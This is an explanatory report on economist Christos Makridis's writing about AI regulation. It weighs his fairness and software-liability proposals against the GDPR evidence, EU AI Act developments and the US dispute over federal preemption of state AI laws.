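# Christos Makridis on AI regulation and innovation policy

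## Who Christos Makridis is and what the dispute over AI rules is about

Christos A. Makridis is an economist at Arizona State University and the polling company Gallup. He mainly researches labour markets, the digital economy and personal finance. He has advised the US government on technology, and he often writes for the press about schools, housing, occupational licences, financial technology and artificial intelligence (AI).

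Makridis appears to favour a limited set of binding national rules on AI, together with industry standards and legal liability for makers of defective software. The evidence for this is direct but sparse, and consists mainly of two co-written texts from 2024. One is a Brookings policy paper, *Fairness in machine learning*, written with Mike Teodorescu of the University of Washington. The other is an article for the legal site Lawfare, *Moving Slow and Fixing Things*, written with Nash and colleagues, which criticises parts of the European Union's approach to AI and recommends that the United States learn from other parts.

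Some of his other work suggests a preference for light-touch regulation, which relies on existing law and adds new rules only where someone has shown a specific harm. The two AI texts don't fit that label well, since both support duties beyond existing US law. He has no known public statement on whether federal law should displace state AI laws, one of the most disputed questions.

### Career and affiliations

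Makridis studied economics and management science and engineering at Stanford University, finishing in 2018. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he worked from July 2018 to August 2019 as an economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president on economic policy. He led the council's cybersecurity, technology and space portfolio, according to Gallup's profile of him.

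In January 2020 Makridis became a senior adviser at the National Artificial Intelligence Institute of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care and benefits to veterans. He was also a founding member of the institute. His papers from this period cover predicting deaths from Covid-19, early warning scores for hospital patients, and the ethical review of medical research that uses AI. This work gave him experience with AI in a large public health system, where the same organisation builds a tool, uses it and answers for its mistakes.

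Makridis no longer holds either government post. His CV, from about 2024, lists the Veterans Affairs post as current, but Gallup's profile for a March 2026 event and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's profile both describe it as a past position.

His main academic post is at Arizona State's W. P. Carey School of Business, where he started in November 2019 and has been an associate research professor since September 2023. He has been a digital fellow at the Stanford lab since August 2020, working on the economics of remote work and AI. He was a senior adviser at Gallup from August 2019 to June 2023 and is now a senior researcher there. According to his profile at the Complexity Science Hub, a Vienna institute where he is associate faculty, he has published more than 120 peer-reviewed articles and more than 300 pieces in the popular press. A small part of that work is about how to regulate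 AI.

He also has ties to free-market think tanks. The libertarian Reason Foundation lists him as a senior fellow working on education, technology policy and economics, though the articles on his page there are about school staffing and housing. He was an adjunct fellow at the Manhattan Institute from July 2021 to October 2022. The Manhattan Institute (2021) announced the appointment in November 2021.

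These posts are weak evidence of what he thinks about any particular AI rule. He has also published with Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations, and some of his writing doesn't fit neatly under a plain free-market label. In an essay excerpted on American Affairs' page about him, he defends a "reframed industrial policy", meaning revised government support for particular industries or regions. He argues that workers with security are more likely to invest in training and adapt to new processes.

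Baylor University's profile of Makridis lists him as founder and chief executive of Dainamic, a financial technology company that offers data science and AI services to small and mid-sized organisations. The profile is undated and Gallup's does not mention the company, so his present role is uncertain. Such a company has a stake in AI rules, which could hurt or help it. Compliance costs can weigh heavily on a small firm, but a recognised standard might help it win customers who would otherwise buy from a better-known rival.

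### The choices at stake: a tool that screens loan applicants

Suppose a lender buys an AI tool to screen loan applicants. The supplier trains a model on records of past loans, the model predicts how likely each new applicant is to repay, and the lender approves those who score above a cut-off. Brookings' *Fairness in algorithmic decision making* describes automated credit decisions as a traditional use of such systems, most of which still rely on older statistical techniques. But lenders increasingly use machine learning, sometimes with data from outside the usual credit file. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, warned that such models can encode many forms of unfairness.

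"Fair" has several exact meanings here, and they can conflict. The following invented figures show how, for two groups of 100 applicants each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Approved, and would repay | 72 | 45 |
| Approved, but would default | 4 | 10 |
| Approval rate, all applicants | 76% | 55% |
| Approval rate, those who would repay | 90% | 90% |
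| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 95% | 82% |

The tool satisfies *equality of opportunity*, because people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. It fails *demographic parity*, which requires similar approval rates overall, and *predictive parity*, which requires that an approval be equally reliable for each group. The supplier can't tune the model to pass every test. Teodorescu and Makridis cite a 2017 proof by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that no system can meet three such group criteria at once. A law that only requires lending tools to be fair therefore leaves the hardest decision, which criterion to use, to whoever applies it. Teodorescu and Makridis suggested equality of opportunity plus a yearly fairness audit as an example of a legal minimum.

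Lawmakers must also decide when the law should act. They can set duties that a supplier must meet before it sells the tool. The EU's AI Act does this for AI systems it calls high-risk, such as those used for credit scoring. The supplier has to manage risks, ensure human oversight and register the system in an EU database. Alternatively, lawmakers can let the supplier sell freely and make it pay if the tool causes harm. Product liability law, for example, requires a maker or seller to pay for harm caused by a defective product.

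Under liability rules, a harmless tool costs its maker little, but the rules work badly when people cannot tell that they have been harmed. A rejected applicant cannot see the training data, the model or how other applicants were treated. In the University of Washington Information School's *Q&A* (2024), Teodorescu agreed that job seekers may never learn that an algorithm unfairly screened them out. He spoke only for himself, but his paper with Makridis also observes that most consumers lack the access they would need to prove harm. Duties before release avoid this problem of proof, but every supplier bears the cost, including those whose tools would have hurt nobody, and officials must choose the tests before they know which failures are common.

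Industry standards can partly get around both difficulties. The Brookings paper gives the example of a borrower who might prefer a lender whose product meets a recognised fairness standard, and even pay more for it. An industry body can usually revise a standard faster than a legislature can revise a law. But the authors concede that firms currently have little commercial reason to pursue fairness and that consumers can rarely see which products meet the criteria, so they want regulation to supply enforcement.

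The dispute is also about scope. A general AI law would cover the loan tool along with medical devices and other systems. Sector-specific regulation sets rules for each field, so the loan tool would fall under lending law. Much of that law already exists in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issues guidance on compliance.

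Supporters of light-touch regulation build on this fact. The International Center for Law & Economics argues in *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* that bias in algorithmic hiring is a discrimination problem that civil rights law already addresses, whether software or a human manager makes the decision. The same reasoning applies to loans. Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* also recommends enforcing existing laws, though Makridis's fellowship there is not evidence that the argument is his.

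The argument is persuasive on the legality of discrimination but weaker on detection, because a ban does not by itself require lenders or anyone else to test a model for discrimination. Teodorescu and Makridis noted that no federal law or industry standard required regular audits of such systems.

Finally, lawmakers must settle which level of government should write the rules. A nationwide lender might face one testing requirement in Colorado, another in New York and none in Texas. Critics call such differing state laws a patchwork. They usually propose federal preemption, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the idea that Congress should override state laws with national standards.

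Congress could preempt state AI laws broadly or narrowly. The International Center for Law & Economics has proposed that Congress displace state laws on the design, development, training and validation of AI models, while leaving states free to enforce general laws such as consumer-protection statutes. Under that plan, a state probably could not require a supplier to test its credit model for bias during development, but it could still sue a lender for deceiving borrowers. Opponents of preemption object to the loss of local control. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) warns that large technology companies could tell Washington what they want, while state representatives would lose the power to protect their residents.

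These choices are independent. Someone could want strict federal rules that displace weaker state ones, or light rules that vary from state to state. In their paper, Teodorescu and Makridis recommend that "national regulations" encode and enforce general fairness tests. This supports a federal role but leaves open whether a state could require more.

### What "evidence-based" can mean

Nearly everyone in this dispute claims to want evidence-based regulation, but the phrase covers two different policies.

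On one reading, regulators should wait for proof of harm. They would leave the loan tool alone until data showed, for instance, that it rejected creditworthy members of one group more often than similar members of another. Light-touch regulation depends on this reading, which is also what the International Center for Law & Economics means when it wants federal agencies to police "demonstrated harms". Waiting for proof protects useful products from rules aimed at imaginary dangers. But someone must collect that proof, and in lending, the lender and its supplier hold the relevant records. If neither has to test the tool or disclose the results, a lack of demonstrated harm may mean only that nobody has checked.

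On the other reading, regulators should test whether a rule works. A state could require yearly audits of lending tools, then compare refusals, complaints and loan costs with those in a similar state without the requirement. If the audits affected only the lenders' expenses, the state would repeal or rewrite the rule. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) takes this approach to Europe. It argues that delay alone would leave the Act's design flaws in place, and that the law needs built-in ways to track its good and bad effects and change course. This version of evidence-based policy allows a legislature to act early, provided it is willing to reverse itself.

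In his writing on AI, Makridis mostly favors testing whether rules work. His paper with Teodorescu advises policymakers to review and update regulations periodically, and the Lawfare article calls for research into how well each of the EU's measures works. Neither text requires proof of harm before every new rule. Calling his position "evidence-based" therefore needs clarification, since the term can also mean requiring proof of harm before regulating, and only that requirement would make him a light-touch regulator.

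### Three kinds of evidence about his views

Makridis's commentary on AI deserves the most weight because it addresses the question directly, but it has limits. He co-wrote both main texts, one of them with three other people, so a given sentence may reflect a compromise or a co-author's expertise. The texts also cover fairly narrow subjects, one fairness in machine learning and the other software security and liability. Neither offers its own policy for the most capable general-purpose models, and both came out before the 2025 fight in Congress over state AI laws.

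He has written more freely about other regulated fields. In *Occupational licensing stifles economic growth and labor market equity*, a newspaper column about California, he argues that licensing rules, with "a few easily identifiable exceptions", protect special interests at the expense of low- and middle-income workers. He and the economist Morris Kleiner also wrote about the costs of licensing in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine. His commentary on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency, bears on how Washington and the states divide authority.

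Such writing shows his general instincts, but applying it to AI takes an extra step. A licence and a pre-release test for a loan tool both require permission before someone can enter a market, but they protect different people from different things. Makridis objects that licences benefit established groups and hurt ordinary workers. A bias test protects loan applicants from a fault they cannot see, so someone could consistently oppose most licences and support the test.

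His statistical studies are another kind of evidence. They cover child-care regulation, market reforms and innovation, and generative AI and artists' jobs; *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) lists the study of artists' jobs among its references. Such studies can estimate what happened to jobs, wages or investment after a rule or technology was introduced, but they cannot by themselves settle what the law should be. If a study found that mandatory bias tests reduced lending by small banks, a reader would still have to decide how much lending to give up for fairer decisions, and the author's own answer might not appear in the results.

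## What he has written about AI rules, liability and Europe

*Moving Slow and Fixing Things*, which Lawfare published on 20 June 2024, is mainly about insecure software. Makridis wrote it with the legal scholars Iain Nash, Scott Shackelford and Hannibal Travis. They begin with "Patch Tuesday", the monthly round of software repairs that Microsoft started in 2003. They object to an industry that sells faulty code, fixes it later and leaves customers to bear the losses in between. They write that AI adds to the problem by making ransomware attacks easier to launch. They want the United States to learn from Europe, which they call a leader in technology governance "even at the risk of harming innovation".

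### Three proposals for American software law

Makridis and colleagues suggest that US policymakers explore extending product liability to losses from security breaches. If a flaw in the loan-screening tool let thieves copy applicants' bank records, an applicant who sued the supplier might run into the economic loss doctrine, which limits claims over defective products when the damage is purely financial. Terms of use that waive the right to sue may also block the claim. The authors think Congress would have to deal with both barriers before liability could work.

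Their model is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. It counts stand-alone software and AI systems as products, and a security weakness that the maker failed to patch can be a defect. People can claim for destroyed or corrupted data, and courts can ease their burden of proof. Liability is no-fault, as the law firm Reed Smith explains, so a claimant must show that a defect caused harm but not that the maker was careless.

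They also favour secure-by-design rules, which require makers to build security into a product before sale. They draw on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires a developer to patch all known vulnerabilities before release, assess the product's security risks, list its third-party components and supply security updates for at least five years. These duties apply even if nobody ever attacks the product. Makers of ordinary products can certify themselves, but "critical" products need an independent assessment.

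Their last proposal is about transparency. US public companies must already report a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material. The authors raise the possibility of wider duties to assess risks and disclose incidents "across all sectors, not just critical infrastructure". They suggest that Congress could take several of these steps at once through the proposed American Privacy Rights Act.

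All three proposals are tentative. Policymakers "could explore" one and "could benefit" from another. The proposals also do little for an applicant rejected by a loan tool that is secure but unfair. Liability for breaches would give her no claim, because there was no breach, and a duty to report cyberattacks would not reveal how the model scored her. The Brookings paper with Teodorescu is the better guide to Makridis's views on that problem.

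### Objections to the AI Act

The article describes the AI Act as dividing AI systems into prohibited, high-risk and non-high-risk ones. Makridis and colleagues call this "broad categorization of risk" a major limitation, because risk has many dimensions and fairness alone has several definitions. For example, credit-scoring systems and medical devices both count as high-risk, though one can wrongly deny someone a loan and the other can injure a patient. This objection could support sector-specific regulation, with separate tests for lending and medicine, but the authors don't argue for that or offer an alternative classification.

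They also complain that people use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and they say this will make the rules hard to enforce. The article defines neither word. In one common usage, a model is interpretable if a person can follow how it works, as with a scorecard that deducts 40 points for each missed payment. A model is explainable if someone can give reasons for its output afterwards, even if the model is too complex to follow. Those reasons may be incomplete or wrong. If a regulator demands one and a lender supplies the other, the two may disagree about whether the lender has complied.

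The objection is a sound criticism of how the Act is drafted, but it doesn't show that the Act requires too much. A legislature could answer it by defining the words and making the duty stricter.

The article's figures for the Act's fines are unreliable. The table compares them with the Act's penalty provisions, as reproduced online in INNOQ's *Article 99*. Percentages are of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

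| Breach | Maximum in the Lawfare article | Maximum in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | €30.3 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties for high-risk systems | €15.14 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
| False or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1.5% | €7.5 million or 1% |

Large companies face the higher amount, and small and medium-sized ones the lower. A small supplier of loan software with a turnover of €10 million could therefore pay at most €300,000 for breaching its high-risk duties. Providers of general-purpose models face separate fines of up to 3% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

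### What the GDPR studies measured

The article's main evidence that European rules are costly comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Makridis and colleagues write that companies exposed to it lost 8% of profits and 2% of sales, and that web traffic fell by 15%.

The profit and sales figures match a working paper from January 2022. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, studied patent-holding firms in 61 countries. They couldn't simply compare European firms with others, because the GDPR also binds foreign companies that serve people in the EU. Instead they gave each industry in each country an exposure score:

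exposure = share of output sold to the EU in 2010 × (0 before 2018, 1 from 2018)

An industry that sold 40% of its output to the EU would score 0 in 2017 and 0.4 in 2018. The authors then tested whether profits and sales fell further at firms with higher scores. The 8% and 2% losses were averages. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much profit, while large ones showed no significant loss.

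Two of the three authors, Frey and Presidente, published a revised, peer-reviewed version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, in March 2024, three months before the Lawfare article. They counted only sales to European consumers, since the GDPR protects personal data. They also left EU firms out of the main sample and adjusted for changes in the European economy, which might otherwise have looked like effects of the law.

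Across all industries, the average loss in profits or sales was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out a sizeable loss. Among technology firms, greater exposure was associated with a 2.1% fall in profits and no significant change in sales. The fall in profits began in 2017, when firms were preparing for the law, and was no longer significant in 2019, though the authors had less data for that year. They do not insist that the GDPR caused the fall. The 8% figure was therefore out of date when the Lawfare article repeated it, and the later work suggests a smaller and perhaps temporary cost.

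The traffic figure matches a different study. In *The Impact of Privacy Regulation on Web Traffic*, Congiu, Sabatino and Sapi (2022) tracked visits to about 5,000 web domains in Europe and the United States and found a long-run fall of roughly 15%, which grew after regulators issued the first large fine. The smallest and largest sites lost more visitors than medium-sized ones. Less effective advertising could explain the fall, but so could users becoming more careful about privacy, which would hardly count as a failure of a privacy law.

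Web data can also mislead. Frey and Presidente warn that people who refuse to let a website record them may disappear from its figures while still using it. Another comparison, *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers* (2022), found slightly fewer page views per visitor but no significant effect on how much new content sites produced or whether they survived.

### Why the authors still want clearer rules

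After listing these costs, Makridis and colleagues still describe a lack of clear rules as a "lose-lose situation" over the long term. The reason they give is market power. They cite research showing that digital markets have become more concentrated, and suggest that lax and ambiguous rules may be to blame.

This is the weakest part of their argument. Frey and Presidente cite several studies in which privacy regulation increased concentration among web technology vendors. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and new systems over far more customers than a small one can. Clear rules may still help small firms understand what a court or customer will expect, but the benefit depends on how much compliance costs.

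The rest of the article gives a better reason. Buyers usually can't inspect software for security flaws, so a maker gains little from being careful, and customers are harmed by the mistakes of careless ones. A common minimum standard would help both customers and careful makers.

The authors acknowledge that such standards cost money, citing a congressional committee report that put the cost of the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, at €20.4 billion to €46.4 billion. They argue that readers should weigh such costs against the "staggering economic harm" from software vulnerabilities, but they don't attempt the calculation.

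One could argue that this counts as light-touch regulation, since product liability is an old body of law and cyberattacks are a demonstrated harm. The article opens by citing the theft of more than $1 billion from US organisations in 2023. The authors also note that some class actions over defective software already succeed without new legislation.

Secure-by-design rules would bind makers of all digital products, including those whose software had never hurt anyone. The transparency duties could reach every sector, and the liability proposal would require Congress to remove existing defences. Together, these proposals amount to moderate new regulation, aimed mostly at software security. The article criticises the AI Act's categories and praises its transparency, but doesn't say whether the United States should pass a similar law.

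### What Europe has done since

Europe has since abandoned one of the measures that the article describes, the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue over damage from AI systems. According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's history of the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also have presumed that an AI system caused the damage unless the company proved otherwise.

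Those powers would have helped the rejected loan applicant prove her case. But Makridis and colleagues noticed that she would first have had to show that the provider had broken the AI Act. If the provider had followed the rules and harmed her anyway, the directive would have offered her no help.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed criticism of EU rules by US Vice President JD Vance, but that the proposal was already in trouble. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

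The withdrawal was a setback for AI-specific liability, but less so for the approach Makridis and his co-authors preferred. A study for the European Parliament had recommended replacing the AI directive with a general law on software liability. The revised Product Liability Directive also remained in place, and it covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, according to Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025).

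A later Lawfare column shows how uncertain the directive's effects are. It calls major vendors' code "comically vulnerable" and says the status quo must change, but compares the directive to a hand grenade. It also notes that the Commission must collect and publish court judgments under the directive. Those judgments could supply some of the research on effectiveness that Makridis and his co-authors asked for.

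The EU has also delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, approved the change on 29 June. According to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026), duties for stand-alone systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products on 2 August 2028. The credit-scoring tool falls under the earlier date. The same law also tightens some rules by banning certain AI-generated sexual deepfakes.

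The reasons for the delay are in dispute. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that it gives policymakers more time to write standards, tools and guidelines. That fits the complaint in Lawfare about unclear rules, since companies were about to face duties without knowing how to meet them. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports that commentators saw American pressure behind the Commission's plan to revise the Act, and that civil society groups feared losing protections they had fought for. Both accounts may be true. Either way, the delay is not evidence that the duties themselves would have harmed innovation, because they had never applied.

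### Whether rules stifle innovation

Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation* cites a German businessman who makes a common complaint about European regulation. He says that European regulators fear the downside of new industries, while Americans wait to learn more before they regulate, and that America has more innovative companies as a result. The comparison is suggestive, but Europe and the United States differ in many other ways, including the supply of venture capital and the size of their technology firms.

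A common reply is that rules create trust. A privacy practitioner argues in Bloomberg Law's *We Need to Stop Pretending That AI Regulation Stifles Innovation* (2025) that AI depends on people's data and that people share data more willingly when they feel protected. This is plausible, though an opinion piece can't show how large the effect is.

A better reply comes from Frey and Presidente's GDPR research, which found that patenting in fields related to the GDPR sped up after the law took effect. Firms that relied on digital services from the EU also spent more on research and development. Companies had to invent ways of handling data that complied with the law, so regulation changed the direction of innovation and in some fields increased it. The study leaves out any benefit to consumers who value privacy, as Frey and Presidente acknowledge, so a fall in profits alone can't show that the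 law did more harm than good.

Makridis's side could reasonably answer that a patent on a compliance tool may be worth much less to customers than the product a company would otherwise have built. Frey and Presidente themselves cite one study that found fewer apps on Google's app store after the GDPR and another that found less venture investment in technology companies. The burden also seems to fall mainly on small firms, which may be the ones most likely to challenge established companies.

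Research described by MIT Sloan found that EU companies cut their computation by 15%. ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* reports that they also stored about a quarter less data than comparable US firms, and that GDPR raised the cost of producing information by 4%. These changes could slow AI development, which needs both data and computing. However, lawmakers wanted companies to hold less personal data, so part of the fall was intended.

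An article from the think tank CEPA also argues that early, general laws might block benefits that nobody can yet foresee, and might preserve human decisions that are themselves biased. It compares AI to steam power, whose regulators dealt with specific problems such as railway safety as they emerged. This is a good argument against a single law for every use of AI, but a weaker one against rules for uses such as lending, where the danger of discrimination is already familiar.

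The evidence supports a narrower claim than "regulation stifles innovation". The GDPR probably imposed costs, especially on small companies, and shifted some effort from new products to compliance. None of these studies tests software liability or secure-by-design rules, which Makridis and his co-authors recommend. Compared with the GDPR, these measures could cost less for firms that already write secure code and much more for firms that don't.

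### His other columns

Makridis's blog has reposts of his columns from City Journal, Fortune, Cointelegraph and other outlets up to 2025. None of the other columns there is about AI rules, and he does not call AI legislation premature or ask for sector-specific regulation of AI in any of them.

Makridis comes closest to a general statement on regulation in a 2025 column about apps that let workers draw their wages before payday. He accepts that "we need some regulations to set guardrails for markets", but complains that many rules do little for consumer safety and have unintended consequences. This is consistent with the Lawfare article, though he was writing about consumer finance.

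A City Journal column is more relevant to the loan tool, though it doesn't mention AI. Makridis criticises a federal rule that requires lenders to collect the race and sexual orientation of small-business loan applicants. In his survey of 2,996 people, 65% opposed sharing their race with a financial institution. He concludes that regulators should look for a way to pursue fair lending while respecting borrowers' privacy.

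The yearly fairness audits that he and Teodorescu suggested have the same problem. An auditor can't compare approval rates between groups without knowing or estimating who belongs to each. Makridis hasn't explained publicly how he would reconcile the two positions. One possibility is to let an independent auditor hold the sensitive data so that the lender never sees it.

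## Federal or state rules: his writing on financial technology and the dispute over AI

Makridis has made no known public statement on state AI laws or federal preemption. Any account of his position is therefore an inference, mostly from two 2025 columns about financial technology, one on stablecoins and the other on apps that pay workers early.

In July 2026 Makridis signed a statement on AI and the economy, according to WIRED Greece's *Η επανάσταση του AI δεν περιμένει κανέναν* (2026). The signatories call for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards helping people, as MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) records. The statement is 88 words long and contains no policy proposal, so it doesn't show whether he wants the federal government or the states to set those guardrails.

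His affiliations don't settle the question either, because the organizations have published different positions. Reason Foundation, where he is a senior fellow, has published a case for a federal moratorium on state laws about the design and performance of AI models. He has also been acting director of the Center for Data Analysis at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Heritage's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* argues that Congress must work with the states. There is no sign that Makridis wrote either piece.

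### Stablecoins: a federal standard with state supervisors

Private companies issue stablecoins and usually tie their value to the US dollar. Holders depend on the issuer to keep enough safe assets to repay them. In March 2025 the United States had no comprehensive stablecoin law. Makridis (2025), in *America must harness stablecoins to future-proof the dollar*, warned that without federal action the country risked "a patchwork of state-by-state rules". He also warned of "regulation by enforcement", in which companies learn what the law requires when an agency takes action against them. He argued that both create uncertainty for entrepreneurs and consumers.

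He did not want regulation to be entirely federal. The STABLE Act, an earlier bill, would have required every issuer to get a bank charter and prior approval from federal banking regulators. Makridis thought this could be "too draconian" for companies that aren't banks. He preferred the GENIUS Act, a Senate bill that he said could allow a financial technology firm or trust company to issue tokens under state supervision. The firm would have to meet strict requirements similar to federal bank rules on liquidity and risk.

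Under this arrangement, Congress sets the standard and a state agency can check whether a company meets it. Arguments about preemption often treat these two jobs as one. Makridis drew on banking history to explain the appeal. Before the 1900s the states had primary authority over banks, which he said led to "fragmentation and problems", but banks could also offer different products. He hoped a common federal framework would bring back that variety without the same problems. He also thought having several issuers under the same rules would keep the system stable if one failed.

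President Trump signed the GENIUS Act later that year. *Stablecoins Strengthen the Dollar and Empower the Developing World* (Makridis, 2025) said the signing gave stablecoins "a real boost" and noted that issuers must hold large reserves of dollars and Treasury bills. He regards a binding federal law as helping innovation, at least in this market. He does not examine how well state supervision has worked.

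The closest equivalent for the loan-screening tool would be a federal testing standard that state banking regulators could enforce. Makridis hasn't proposed one, but some of his reasoning applies. A supplier that sells to lenders nationwide has to learn each state's rules, and it may delay a product if it can't predict them. He has also criticised regulation by enforcement for the uncertainty it creates, and a lender faces that uncertainty when it doesn't know how a regulator will apply an old discrimination law to a new model. This criticism is awkward for supporters of light-touch regulation, because they rely on existing law.

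The analogy between stablecoins and AI is weaker because lawmakers don't agree on what to test for in fair lending models. Stablecoin regulators can agree to test whether an issuer can return a dollar for every token, and an auditor can count the reserves. The main definitions of fairness conflict, so Congress would have to choose between them before it could write a national standard.

Harm from stablecoins also crosses state lines more easily than harm from lending software. A token that an issuer sells under one state's lax rules can circulate in all the others, so every state has an interest in a federal minimum, while a loan tool that a lender uses only in Texas mainly affects Texans. The stablecoin argument therefore fits the most capable general-purpose models, whose failures could cross state lines, better than it fits lending software.

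State laws can also differ without causing much trouble. The Lawfare article, which favours federal baselines for privacy and cybersecurity, notes that lawsuits over data security remain viable partly because many states have similar laws. If most states copied one another's rules for loan tools, suppliers would have less need for a federal law.

### Early wages and the problem of old categories

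Early access to wages typically costs $1 to $5 per transaction, according to Makridis, and some providers charge workers nothing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, under its previous leadership, had classified these services as consumer loans. That brought them under the Truth in Lending Act, a federal law that requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit.

Makridis thinks this was a mistake. The worker has already earned the money, so in his view an advance creates no new debt. Providers charge no interest, ask for no collateral and impose no penalty if the worker doesn't repay. He argues that the added compliance costs force providers to charge workers more or leave the market, which could push workers back to payday loans with annual rates above 300%.

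An example shows why the label matters. Suppose a worker draws $100 ten days before payday and pays a $3 fee. As an annual rate, the fee comes to:

(3 ÷ 100) × (365 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.10, or 110%

The small fee and the high rate are both accurate. The fee suits Makridis's argument better, since few people would think of $3 as an expensive loan. But someone who paid it every two weeks would spend $78 a year for early access to their own wages, and might want to know that in advance. His objection to the loan label doesn't remove the need for some disclosure. He seems to accept this, since he wants policymakers to ensure transparency and says that markets need some regulatory guardrails.

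For AI, the column suggests that lawmakers should look at what a product does rather than which existing category it resembles. That is a reason not to define AI so broadly that the definition covers a simple spreadsheet for ranking borrowers. It wouldn't help the supplier of the loan tool, though, because the tool helps decide who gets credit, and lending law covers that kind of decision.

The column also has little bearing on federal preemption. Makridis asked a federal agency to change how it applied a federal law. Either Congress or a state legislature could take the same advice when defining AI.

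### How Congress, the president and the states have divided

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of a large budget bill. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, noted that the moratorium covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models. That phrase would probably have included the loan tool.

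Supporters softened the plan as it moved through Congress. They renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, added exceptions for generally applicable laws and tied it to new federal broadband money, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Senate still voted 99–1 to remove it. That vote probably overstates opposition to preemption, because a senator who wanted a national AI law might have opposed a moratorium that came without one.

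House Republican leaders returned to the idea in November 2025, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Some Republican state leaders joined the opposition, according to Schneier on Security, which listed Utah and Texas as well as California and New York among the states with laws at risk.

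*The Politics of AI Regulation* (National Law Review, 2026) summarises Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. In it, he called for a national standard, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and used federal funding as leverage.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. One possible argument is that a law violates the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states can burden interstate trade, especially by favouring their own companies. In a commentary on the order, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that the best-known state laws on advanced models would probably survive such a challenge, though the task force might defeat others.

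Political pressure has had more visible effects. Tennessee lawmakers gutted a bill on advanced models after the White House intervened, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. In Missouri, a broad AI liability bill faced concern that the state could lose $900 million in federal broadband funding.

The White House released a draft legislative framework on 20 March 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create nationwide AI rules. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that preemption would need this kind of bipartisan compromise. The draft act doesn't appear to have become law. In November 2026, New York was registering AI developers under its own act, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

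States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's policy director, quoted in Fortune (2026) in June. Three states now have laws that apply to developers of the largest models. The table draws on The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| State | Main duties | Start |
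|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

Other state laws deal with everyday uses of AI. Connecticut requires employers to tell job applicants when they are interacting with an AI system, Fortune reported. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and has since weakened it.

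### Why one national rule might be better

The economic case for preemption starts with fixed compliance costs, which burden small companies most. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, puts the yearly cost of new rules at nearly $16,000 for small businesses in California. That is about 8% of revenue for a shop that takes in $200,000 a year and 0.08% for a firm that takes in $20 million.

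His cost figure includes privacy and cybersecurity requirements, so a federal law that overrode only state AI rules would leave some of that cost in place. His point about firm size is still sound, and it matches what researchers found about small technology firms under Europe's privacy law.

In the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, the economist Sebastien Laye says a company facing different state rules can build the strictest state's rules into every product or sell different versions in different places. Building in the strictest rules gives one state's legislature influence over customers who never voted for it. Selling different versions raises costs and may leave people in some states with fewer products. Laye says Colorado's law, for example, would require national banks to rebuild their models for that state or remove features for everyone.

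Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, shared some of this concern. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer told Congress that Polis had asked it to preempt laws like the one he had signed. Polis's request makes the complaint hard to dismiss as industry lobbying.

A Cato Institute paper argues that state and local governments should also consider opportunity costs, the benefits people lose when a rule discourages a useful product. For example, a lender might never offer an AI tool that would have approved more creditworthy people with little credit history. Nobody can directly count the loans that were never made, so legislators may give them too little weight.

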